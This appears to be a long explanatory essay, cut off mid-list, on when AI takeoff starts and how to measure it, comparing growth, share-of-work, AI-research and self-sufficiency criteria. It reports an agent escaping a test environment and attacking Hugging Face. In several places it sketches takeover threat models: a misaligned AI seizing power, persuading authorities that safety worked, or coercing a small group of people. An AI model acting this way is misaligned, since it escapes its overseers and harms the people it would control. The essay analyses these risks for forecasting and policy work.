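# When AI takeoff starts, how to measure it, and where the first human-level AI will be put to work

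## What takeoff is and why its start is disputed

AI takeoff is the period in which AI moves from about human-level ability to far beyond it, or in which its effects on the world grow very fast. The term grew out of arguments over whether a single AI project could outpace the rest of the world within weeks, or whether the change would come through the whole economy. People still use the term in both senses, which causes a lot of the confusion about when takeoff starts. A model can get much better inside a laboratory while little changes outside it, so two people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether takeoff has begun.

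People disagree publicly about whether takeoff has started. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that "the takeoff has started". In July 2026 he said that we are now in the singularity, an older word for much the same event, and Elon Musk said the same. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reported both remarks a week after an agent running on OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident did not prove that the singularity had begun, because the agent was pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut it down. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows 12 indicators of explosive growth (economic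 growth about ten times faster than today's), found "no decisive evidence of transformation" as of July 1, 2026.

These claims are compatible. Altman was referring to what the models can do and how much they speed up research, Jackson was looking for machines with their own goals, and the Stanford group looks at economic data.

### Bostrom's definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition of takeoff in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Takeoff begins when a machine reaches roughly human-level general intelligence and ends at strong superintelligence, which he defines as intelligence "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal" (quoted in Barnett, 2020, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*). Bostrom measures the interval in clock time. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes,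 hours or days. He chose these bands because governments could react over decades, and engineers could test each stronger system before building the next, whereas over hours only preparations already in place would count.

Bostrom also offered a simple account of what sets the speed, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* writes as an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

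Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, because success would attract money and talent. It would rise faster still after the "crossover", when the AI starts doing most of the work of improving itself. He thought recalcitrance would probably fall or hold steady, so he concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one.

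The guide illustrates how far away crossover can be. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. Google saves 0.05% of its work time, so its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is tiny, and it becomes large only when the product does most of what the company's workers do. The guide also expresses doubt that Bostrom had shown why an AI project would get to that point quickly. That objection is fair, because promising technologies often attract more effort without setting off an explosion.

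### Hanson's alternative: an input without a date

Bostrom's clock needs a moment at which to start. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), built a model that has no such moment. He treats machine intelligence as an input to production, like labour or factories, which firms buy more of as it gets cheaper. In his simplest version, output is

Y = A·Lᵅ·Kᵝ·Mᵞ

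where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents say how much each input matters. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines smart enough to replace them. While such machines cost more than they would earn, nobody builds any. Once computer prices fall far enough, investors build as many as pay for themselves, and the labour force no longer grows only as fast as the human population.

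The effect on growth is dramatic. Hanson's steady growth rate works out as

g = (a + s·h + c·p) / (1 − β − c)

with a for the growth of general technology, h for population growth and p for the rate at which computer prices fall. The weights s and c belong to human labour and to computers. Hanson set a at 1% and h at 1.5%, had computer prices halve every two years (a p of about 35%), and put β at 0.5. Before machine intelligence, s is 0.25 and c is 0.02, and the economy grows 4.3% a year. Afterwards the whole weight of labour moves over to computers, so that s is 0 and c is 0.27, and growth jumps to 45%, a doubling every 18 months. If some jobs stay exclusively human, leaving s at 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months.

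The simplest version of Hanson's model still has a sudden switch. His fuller version ranks jobs by how large an advantage people have over computers, and computers take over one kind of job after another, so he could write that there is "no special date" on which anyone invents machine intelligence.

Hanson held to this view in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), where he argued that most innovation consists of many small steps and suggested tracking the automation of American jobs as a proxy for AI progress. He already had about 20 years of ratings for some 800 job categories, and the factors that predicted which jobs were automated had barely changed. He also put human-level AI at least a century away, which now looks far too long, but his suggestion to track job automation doesn't depend on that estimate.

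### How the choice of end points changes the answer

Barnett compiled his review because when he asked people who argued for "slow" or "fast" takeoff what they meant, they described something he hadn't expected. Hanson's scenario, for example, is often called slow takeoff because no single project gets far ahead of the rest of the world, yet it allows the world economy to double within months. Barnett also lists a position he calls "no takeoff", in which yearly growth never reaches about 30%. Someone who holds that position can still expect superintelligent computers, which would count as takeoff by Bostrom's definition.

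In *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, Tobias Baumann makes the sharpest objection to Bostrom's starting point. Machines beat people at chess and Go long before they had much common sense, and Baumann expects such unevenness to last. If it does, AI will match people at every intellectual task only once it catches up at its weakest one, and by then it will be far ahead at most of the others. So "human-level AI", which Bostrom treats as the start of takeoff, would mark roughly the end of the transition.

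There are good reasons to expect AI's abilities to be uneven across tasks. Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), lists features that make a task easier for AI: plenty of training data, answers that are easier to check than to produce, and mistakes that have minor consequences. AI may take years longer to master tasks without these features. The essay *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) uses the example of OpenAI's model o3, which some commentators had called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a common name for human-level AI. A more competent system of the same design would play superhuman chess by downloading a chess engine, but it could not learn a new skill from experience without further training. Whether it counts as human-level depends on who chooses the tasks. A workable definition of human-level AI is AI that can do about everything a skilled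 person can do at a computer, though people can still disagree about what "about everything" includes.

Baumann would rather measure the share of global economic activity that comes from AI systems acting autonomously, and time how long it takes to rise from 10% to 90%. He admits it may be hard to separate AI's contribution from other contributions. He also questions whether clock time is the right unit. The world economy doubles about every 20 years, so he counts each doubling as 20 years of "economic time". He also suggests "political time", which adjusts for the pace of social change.

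The choice matters a great deal if growth speeds up. Hanson's economy doubles every 18 months. If AI's share of it went from 10% to 90% in three years, Bostrom's bands would make that a moderate takeoff, but it would last 40 years in economic time.

### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Some of this disagreement disappears once the two senses of "takeoff" have separate names. In the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), Davidson calls the speed at which AI's abilities improve "capabilities takeoff" and the speed at which its effects grow "impact takeoff". Fast progress in one makes fast progress in the other more likely, but one can be fast while the other is slow. Regulation, safety worries or slow-moving firms could delay the impact of very capable systems for decades. Impact takeoff could also be the faster of the two. Rules might keep AI out of nearly all work until a misaligned system,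 one pursuing goals its makers never intended, seized power by force. AI's impact would then arrive all at once, well after the capability did.

In the growth model that Davidson uses, an unlimited supply of AI thinking raises world output only about fourfold if the stock of machines and buildings and the level of technology stay fixed, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as the bricks in a house. He therefore treats economic output as a lagging indicator that may not rise until long after AI has dangerous capabilities. In 2023 he guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, and that putting it to work across the economy would take about ten years if it was safe to use. He stressed that these guesses were rough and not confident ones.

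*AGI is not a milestone* goes further and denies that any capability threshold will bring sudden effects. Electricity, computing and the internet all took decades to spread, and annual economic growth averaged below 3% even in the Industrial Revolution. According to the essay, AGI is a poor milestone because, unlike a nuclear explosion, it would be neither unmistakable nor immediate in its consequences. This is a strong argument against expecting the economy to jump as soon as a company announces AGI. It is a weaker argument against the idea that AI could speed up AI research, because that wouldn't require the technology to spread beyond a few buildings. The essay itself recommends early-warning systems for that case.

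### What people propose to watch

Proposals for a start criterion, an observable condition that says takeoff has begun, mostly fall into three families:

- **Economic growth.** Takeoff starts when output grows much faster than it has in modern times. Paul Christiano's definition, which compares the lengths of successive doublings of world output, belongs here.
- **Share of work.** Takeoff starts when AI can do, or actually does, some fraction of the work people do. Baumann counts what AI does, and Davidson counts what it could readily do.
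- **Contribution to AI research.** Takeoff starts when AI makes AI progress some multiple faster than it would otherwise be.

The research criterion concerns AI R&D, the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. A researcher has an idea, such as a change to how a model learns from its mistakes, and designs an experiment to test it, usually on a small model that is cheap to train. The researcher then writes the code and runs the experiment, which can occupy a cluster of chips for hours or weeks. Finally, the researcher analyses the results and decides whether to test the idea at a larger scale. Even if an AI wrote all the code instantly, everyone might still have to wait for the chips, so a large speedup at one step can produce only a small speedup overall.

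A common unit for measuring AI progress is effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012, so algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. A company that also quadrupled the computing power used in its training run would have twelve times the effective compute of the year before. Better research can raise algorithmic efficiency without new chips, which is why an AI that does research worries people more than one that does bookkeeping.

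### An invented timeline

The years and figures below are made up. Suppose takeoff starts under the research criterion when AI doubles the speed of AI progress, under the work criterion when AI does 10% of paid work, and under the growth criterion when the world economy grows more than 5% a year.

| Invented year | Speed of AI progress, compared with no AI help | Paid work done by AI | World growth | Criterion newly met |
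|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2 times | 2% | 3% | AI research |
| 2031 | 5 times | 10% | 3.5% | Share of work |
| 2035 | 8 times | 35% | 6% | Economic growth |

A government that dates takeoff by research would act in 2028. It would want to know what AI companies are running internally, how well they protect their models from theft, and whether anyone can stop a training run that looks dangerous. It would have to ask for the powers to do this while employment figures still looked normal, and if progress then stalled, it would have burdened the industry for little benefit. A government that dates takeoff by the share of work would wait until 2031 and focus on unemployment insurance, retraining and a tax system that relies on wages. By then, AI companies would have made more progress in three years than they would have made in six without AI's help. A government that waits for growth would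 start in 2035, when it would have good statistics but little remaining influence over how the technology is built.

Companies would also differ over which date matters. An AI developer would need to tighten controls on its internal systems in 2028 and decide how many chips should go to research instead of customers. An insurance firm could reasonably ignore 2028, but by 2031 it would be rethinking whom it hires. A builder of power stations needs years of lead time, so it would regret having waited for the growth figures.

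### Where the first human-level systems will work

The rows in that table are ordered on the assumption that AI will transform AI research before it transforms ordinary work. Whether it does will largely determine which criterion is met first.

Davidson expects AI to automate AI research sooner than the wider economy. AI R&D has lots of code to learn from and requires little handling of physical objects. AI researchers also know their own tasks best, and they can start using a new tool without persuading a customer or, usually, a regulator. If he is right, by the time AI can do a fifth of the tasks in the wider economy, it will be doing more than a fifth of AI research, and the remaining tasks will be automated sooner than they otherwise would. The research criterion would be met early, and the other criteria would be met sooner as a result. Altman had something like this in mind when he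 called AI-assisted research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement".

Hanson's model doesn't treat AI research as a special case, though. Computers first take the jobs where their advantage over people is greatest, so research is automated early only if it happens to be one of those jobs. *AGI is not a milestone* gives some reasons why it might not be, or why automating it might matter less than Davidson thinks: limits on computing power and cost, skills that a system may learn only through real-world experience, and researchers' tendency to concentrate on popular ideas. If those obstacles are serious enough, the first human-level systems could spend most of their time on customer service, accounts and ordinary software. AI's share of paid work might then pass 10% while AI research still moved at close to its old pace, and the first clear sign of takeoff would appear in employment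 figures rather than a laboratory's internal records.

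## Defining the start by economic growth or by the share of work AI can do

Economic growth is an attractive criterion for the start of takeoff because governments already measure it and using it doesn't require defining intelligence. The best-known version comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In February 2018 he proposed calling takeoff slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

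An economy that doubles in n years grows by 2^(1/n) − 1 a year, which gives these rates:

| World output doubles in | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly today's pace) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Even Christiano's slow takeoff needs growth averaging about six times today's rate over four years. If growth ran at 6%, 12%, 22% and 40% in successive years and then hit 100%, output would multiply by 2.03 in the first four years, so the takeoff would count as slow. If growth in those four years were instead 3%, 6%, 12% and 40%, output would rise by only 71% before the same 100% year, and the takeoff would count as fast.

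The test classifies takeoffs by their shape and doesn't date their start. The most natural start date to take from it is the beginning of the four-year doubling, but nobody can be sure that such a doubling has begun until it is nearly over.

In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in n years without having first doubled in 4n years, and found one clear case and one probable one. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, probably with no earlier doubling in 24,000 years. Estimates for such early dates are sparse, so both cases are weak evidence. Still, the Industrial Revolution counts as a slow takeoff by this test, and a fast takeoff would be the first in 5,000 years.

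### Would slow progress show up in growth?

Christiano expects a slow takeoff because, before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that should already be changing the economy a great deal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, disputed this argument in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He agreed that there is always some precursor, but not that a precursor with 95% of the technology has close to 95% of the effect. He gave the example of chimpanzees, which have most of the brain machinery that people have but haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also expected regulation to keep weaker AI out of the economy, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval takes up most of the time. He mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI abruptly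 killed everyone, with no period of explosive growth.

Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI companies try to make each system useful, so progress in usefulness should be smoother for AI than it was between chimpanzees and people. This seems right, since companies sell their weaker systems instead of waiting for the final one. But it doesn't show that these sales will double the world economy before something much stronger arrives. If Yudkowsky is right that the stronger system will come first, a government that dates takeoff by growth would never see it start.

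Even smooth progress can fail the test for arithmetical reasons. The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a case where AI's output grows steadily, but from so small a base that it hardly matters until it is about to overtake everything else. A reply below the post, evidently by Christiano, works out where the boundary lies. It assumes that AI can replace people perfectly, so world output is what people produce plus what AI produces. If AI's output triples every year, the first one-year doubling happens when AI goes from producing as much as people do to producing three times as much, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI was producing only 1/81 as much as people, so the total was about 1. With some ordinary growth in what people produce, output just about doubles over those four years, so the takeoff barely counts as slow.

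If AI's output grows slightly faster, quadrupling every year, the takeoff counts as fast instead. The first one-year doubling of total output then starts when AI produces only half as much as people, and takes the total from 1.5 to 3. Over the preceding four years, the total has risen by 50% to 70%, depending on how fast human output grows.

In his reply, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at 40% to 50%, up from 30% when he proposed the test, with nearly all of the probability on cases close to the boundary. He thought AI's output was already growing faster than threefold a year. But people and AI produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone, which raises output earlier and makes takeoff slower. Another commenter thought this effect would be too small to matter. Christiano also expected takeoff to be fast by some reasonable measures of output and slow by others,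 depending on how much value they place on AI research compared with other thinking, which is a weakness in a test designed to settle an argument.

### Transformative AI

The longtime AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. AI could therefore meet the definition before growth speeds up. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo noted in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that Cotra's definition seemed to be the standard one by the end of 2020. If the economy starts out growing 3% a year, ten times faster is 30% a year, which doubles output in about two years and eight months.

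Cotra's definition assumes that AI has been put to every profitable use. A system could therefore be transformative on the day its training ends, even if the economy goes on growing at 3% because regulators, cautious managers or a shortage of chips limit its use. This makes the definition a measure of capability expressed in economic units. No statistic can confirm that a system meets it, because someone has to estimate how fast the economy would grow if every profitable use had already happened.

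### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Kokotajlo prefers Cotra's definition to one under which takeoff starts only once output doubles in a year, but he thinks growth is the wrong thing to watch. He cares more about the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could be the day a company deploys a dangerous system or finishes training one. It could also come years earlier, if less advanced systems had already caused that loss.

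Kokotajlo argues that faster growth and a point of no return would both be delayed effects of AI's capabilities. They would arrive together only if the skills that raise output appeared at about the same time as the skills that let an AI, or the people using it, take control, and if the two delays were about equally long. He sees no particular reason to expect either coincidence, so he puts the burden of proof on people who treat growth as a proxy for danger.

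He then gives reasons why growth might take longer. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and firms have to design products, build factories and compete with established rivals. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run couldn't do that, but it might be able to direct a political faction from behind the scenes. Taking power can also be quick, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI might not need to conquer anyone. If the method meant to make it safe had failed, it would only have to help persuade the authorities that the method had worked, which many respected people would already be saying.

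Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and he thinks it was already too late for people elsewhere to do much about it. Growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850. He has since said he takes seriously Christiano's objection to this precedent. Parts of Europe were already growing unusually fast by 1700. In the Maddison Project's data, Britain's population rose by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, nearly three times the rate of the previous five centuries. Growth in the leading countries would therefore have given more warning than growth in the world total.

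He also describes two futures in which Christiano's test gives a misleading answer. In the first, new technology takes several years to spread, so the point of no return comes while growth is still at 3%. By then AI has advanced gradually, with many alarming incidents to learn from, and everyone is worried. Growth later jumps from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%, so the test classifies the takeoff as fast. In the second, a government requisitions the country's big computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI quickly neutralizes its opposition, but it is too expensive to transform the economy soon. Output therefore doubles over four years before it doubles in one, and the test classifies the takeoff as slow.

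For judging the speed of takeoff, Kokotajlo would rather ask five things about the period before the point of no return:

- whether smaller failures give warning of larger ones
- whether the important AI systems differ from one another
- whether people are alarmed about the risk
- whether many projects share the lead
- how strange the world has become

These are closer to what a government would want to know, but he admits that they lack precise criteria. Without them, two people could look at the same year's events and disagree about all five.

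### What growth measures are still good for

Barnett, commenting on the essay, gave another reason to expect growth to lag. He quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt on technologies with very wide uses, such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer. These technologies require costly restructuring and may at first reduce output, productivity and employment. A dip in growth would therefore be compatible with the beginning of takeoff.

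In a conversation that Kokotajlo reports, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. He argued that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than past products, so firms will have months or years to deploy each version before a substantially better one replaces it. His argument is strongest for software that customers can start using the same day, and weaker for anything that needs a factory or a licence.

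Another objection is that there are many more ways to be economically useful than to seize control, so some acceleration in growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that speeding up growth might require automating something like 30% of human tasks, and that by then at least one route to a point of no return could be open. This shows that either could happen first, but it gives less support to the stronger claim he made in a later review of the essay, that the point of no return will probably come first.

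He thinks one economic measure, the market value of the leading AI companies, is significantly better than output. Investors try to price in a technology's future earnings, so share prices could move years before growth does. They also move for many other reasons, such as changes in interest rates.

Price indexes make output a particularly poor guide to extreme progress. Suppose half of what people buy becomes ten times cheaper and the other half keeps its price. The old shopping basket then costs 55% of what it did, so the same money buys about 1.8 times as much. If the first half instead becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs just over 50% of what it did, and the same money buys twice as much. A thousandfold difference in what AI has achieved barely changes the result, because the goods it hasn't made cheaper account for most of the basket's cost.

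For some purposes, economic growth is still the best measure available. It reflects every bottleneck, including those nobody thought to model, and a company can't raise it with an impressive demonstration. Forecasts of growth can eventually be checked, unlike forecasts of "general intelligence". Growth is also what a finance ministry needs to know about. But it measures what AI has already done to the economy, so ordinary growth isn't evidence that nothing dangerous is close. The economist William Nordhaus has proposed more detailed tests on national accounts, but they have the same limitation.

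### Davidson's 20%-to-100% model

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, the foundation he worked for, puts the start of takeoff much earlier, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. Takeoff ends when AI could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020, so an hour of a surgeon's judgement counts for more than an hour of filing. A cognitive task is any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could do remotely. Even a plumber's job includes some, such as looking at a pipe to work out what is wrong with it.

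"Readily" means that an organisation would find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange its work so that AI could take over the task, and that it could finish within a year if it made this a priority. "Automate" also requires enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who now does the task.

Davidson admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary place to start. He rejected 5% because a single success, such as self-driving vehicles, might be enough to reach it, and 50% because the world might already have been transformed by then. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for labour, so 20% of that work is worth about $10 trillion a year. In 2023 he thought AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks.

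Takeoff as Davidson defines it also ends about where Bostrom's begins. Davidson expects AI to go from doing all cognitive tasks to superintelligence in less than a year unless people deliberately slow it down, so he thinks the more important disagreement is about the years before human-level AI.

To estimate how long those years will last, Davidson divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all tasks than AI that can do a fifth of them. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, though he thinks anything from 10 to 100 million times is plausible. The evidence is weak and conflicting. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might cover the distance, which makes about 90,000 times. Comparisons of brain size with intelligence suggest only 10 to 100 times, but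 they don't account for the possibility that AI will be far better at some tasks than at others, which would increase the distance.

The speed is the growth of effective compute in the largest training run, which is a product of three things:

effective compute = software × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

The growth rates of multiplied quantities add, so progress on any of the three helps. Davidson assumes that when AI can do about 6% of tasks, the world "wakes up" to its potential and investment rises faster. The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run then triples each year until it hits a ceiling. Total spending on chips doubles about every three years, and software efficiency doubles about every 2.2 years. With human investment alone, the effective compute in the largest run grows about threefold a year on average, so a 10,000-fold increase takes eight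 years. A more careful version of the calculation, which includes extra bottlenecks, gives 12 years.

Each increase in effective compute lets AI do more tasks, including some of the work of designing chips and writing better algorithms. Better chips and algorithms raise effective compute directly. AI also raises world output, which leaves more money to spend on the next training run. In Davidson's simulations, these feedback loops make takeoff about 2.5 times as fast, cutting the 12 years to five.

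The size of the help depends on how badly the remaining human tasks hold everything up. If AI takes over a share x of tasks, people can move to the rest, and output rises by a factor of at least

1 / (1 − x)

AI can also do its own tasks on a vastly larger scale than people did, which raises output further. There is a limit, because doing one task more and more doesn't make up for a shortage of another. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input can replace another. Below 1, the scarcer input limits output. Davidson's best guess works out at about two-thirds, which puts the upper limit at

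1 / (1 − x)³

Automating 20% of tasks raises output by a factor of between 1.25 and about 2. Automating half raises it by a factor of 2 to 8, and automating three-quarters by a factor of 4 to 64. He applies the same formula to research, which is why the last stretch goes much faster than the first. These figures leave out machines and buildings, which he adds in the full model as a further limit on output.

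Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with varying assumptions and then adjusted the results by judgement. Each row of the table gives the chance that takeoff lasts no longer than the time shown.

| Chance | Simulations, whole economy | Davidson's own view, whole economy | Davidson's own view, AI software and hardware research only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years | 1 year |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years | 2 years |
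| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years | 5 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years | 12 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years | 25 years |

His own range is wider at both ends because he added some probability of a sudden jump in capabilities and allowed for ordinary delays in gathering data, deploying AI and moving workers to new jobs. Takeoff looks longer for research tasks because it starts earlier. By the time AI can do a fifth of the tasks in the economy, it may already be doing two-fifths of the research tasks.

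The result depends heavily on how hard human-level AI is to train. When Davidson cut his typical estimate of the computing power needed by a factor of 100,000, the median length of takeoff in the simulations fell from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the median year for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033. The median of three years is best read as a consequence of his assumptions about investment and the size of the gap, since nobody has measured either.

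This definition also has problems. Davidson acknowledges that the share of tasks AI can do is hard to measure and depends on how much one is willing to pay for the AI, and that new tasks keep appearing. The 2020 weights make forecasts comparable by keeping the target fixed, but they become less relevant as the mix of work changes.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

The research group Epoch AI, which coded Davidson's model, later built its own model, GATE (2025), with a similar feedback loop. Investors pay for chips and for research on hardware and software, which raises effective compute. Increasing the effective compute used in training lets AI do a larger share of tasks, while the computing power used to run AI determines how much of that work it does. Output rises, and part of it is reinvested in chips, factories and research.

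GATE differs most from Davidson's model in how it handles investment. Davidson assumes a wake-up moment and sets the growth of spending after it by judgement, which he calls one of the model's limitations. In GATE, a planner looks ahead and divides output between consumption and different kinds of investment to make people as well off as possible over time. Spending on AI can therefore surge years before AI has earned much, because the planner foresees the payoff. Real investors lack this foresight, so early spending in a model like this will tend to be far higher than they would risk.

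In GATE, investment is an early sign of takeoff, followed by a rise in the share of tasks automated and then by economic growth, so the date of takeoff depends on which measure is used. But the basic model assumes that AI is put to use soon after it becomes capable, provided there is enough computing power. It therefore leaves out most of the delay between ability and use that worries Kokotajlo.

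### Tasks AI could do and tasks it does

People use "automation" for both the share of tasks AI could do and the share it actually does, and they often confuse the two. The share it actually does is called deployment breadth, meaning how much of the economy's work AI does and across how many kinds of job. The example below uses an invented economy, with each kind of work weighted by its value.

| Kind of work | Share of all cognitive work | AI could readily do | AI does |
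|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| Office administration and accounts | 30% | 50% | 8% |
| Health and education | 30% | 20% | 2% |
| Trades, transport and personal care | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Whole economy | 100% | 32% | 8.3% |

AI could readily do 32% of this economy's cognitive work, so takeoff by Davidson's definition is well under way. But AI actually does 8.3% of that work. If that share grew by half every year, it would pass 20% in a little over two years and reach 32% in more than three, by which time AI would be far more capable.

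The total also doesn't show that AI use is concentrated in one industry. Software makes up a tenth of the work in the table but 60% of the work AI does. A government worried about unemployment would learn more from the separate rows, which show one industry in upheaval and three that have barely changed. A sensible criterion for deployment breadth might require AI to do, say, 10% of the work in most industries.

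By Davidson's definition, employers could close most of this gap within a year if they all made it a priority. So any remaining gap comes mainly from habit, regulation, distrust and other demands on managers' attention. These obstacles can last for decades, but they can also disappear quickly once a competitor overcomes them.

Deployment breadth is countable in principle, and records of AI use now make rough counts possible. But like growth, it can lag far behind ability. Davidson expects a much shorter gap than his model implies between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to output and AI that could kill everyone. He thinks the deadly capability could plausibly even come first.

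### A self-sufficient AI population

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026), by then at the AI-testing organisation METR, proposed a milestone that needs neither growth figures nor a list of tasks. The milestone is a completely self-sufficient AI population, meaning a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power stations, factories and robots, that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra was responding to claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was already more or less AGI. She disagreed, partly because it couldn't run a vending machine at a profit, but she found the argument over the word unproductive and suggested asking instead when a self-sufficient AI population will exist.

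That is a very demanding condition. To avoid shutting down, the systems would have to keep repairing the power supply and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build new data centres, all through machines they controlled. Over longer periods, they would have to find new materials as old ones ran out and invent technology no person had thought of.

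The milestone avoids several difficulties with the other definitions. It doesn't depend on price indexes, on how anyone weights tasks, or on phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks", which people read in very different ways. It also relates directly to the danger Cotra works on, since a misaligned AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself.

Self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. If people still build and maintain the power stations by hand, the AI systems may not survive without those people. In Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter where the essay first appeared, Cotra calls the milestone's dependence on deployment an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own operations within a couple of years of being able to, because they like new technology and face fewer rules than firms that sell to the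 public. Someone who expects this to take decades disagrees with her about the world, and the milestone makes that disagreement clear.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and that it is more likely than not within ten. In a debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee put the chance of this happening within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

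Lee's doubts are mostly about the physical side. He had visited a company whose sidewalk delivery robots worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots were still far from common. Humanoid robots need better hands and have to run for years without constant repair. He also said that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories from textbooks, because so much of the knowledge is in workers' heads. Cotra replied that companies would have trained AI on that knowledge by then because it would be profitable, and that very capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. She thinks robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, and if so, progress in AI would remove much of the obstacle. Lee is more convincing on how slowly physical industries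 usually scale up, but his examples come from businesses with thin profits, and automating chip-making would be about as profitable as automating any industry.

Self-sufficiency would come late in any takeoff, so it is a poor criterion for when takeoff starts. Cotra warns that AI could take control while still relying on people for physical work, and that nobody should wait for self-sufficiency before adopting safeguards. In the debate, she suggested an earlier indicator, the number of people needed to keep the existing AI population running. She guesses that this number is now in the tens of millions. Lee thinks it will stay very high for a long time, because even a nearly automatic mine in Chile needs someone on site for the 1% of the work that machines can't do. Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain of production, from mines to power stations, and track the number as it falls. Once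 it reached the thousands, an AI would need to coerce or recruit only a small group of people.

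## Defining the start by AI's contribution to AI research

Criteria based on AI's contribution to AI research put the start of takeoff much earlier than criteria based on self-sufficiency, and probably earlier than those based on economic growth. Some people define the start by what an AI could do in place of a company's researchers, and others by how fast AI is progressing.

### Automated coders and automated researchers

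The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo runs, uses a series of milestones that begins with the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is an AI that can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher faster, and is cheap enough to run as many copies. That job includes judging which experiments are worth running, a skill the group calls research taste.

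No company will face the choice in the first definition, so Lifland and colleagues translate it into coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes the company's software engineers. They associate the Automated Coder with an uplift of about 20. Their full model gives 32, but it leaves out the possibility that AI does coding tasks less efficiently than people, so they expect the true figure to be a little lower. Kokotajlo's median estimate of coding uplift in August 2026 was 2.

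Coding is only part of research, though, and Thomas Kwa of METR considers the case where the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck. If researchers spend half their time coding, an AI that writes all their code instantly can at most double their output. So AI progress might speed up only modestly when an Automated Coder arrives. A Superhuman AI Researcher would remove this particular bottleneck, but takeoff might have started well before then.

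### Company thresholds

AI companies have their own reasons to define this moment, because their safety policies call for stronger precautions once AI can speed up AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, has a threshold for automated R&D that a model can meet by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Anthropic will also consider the threshold met if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has these conditions:

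- Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.
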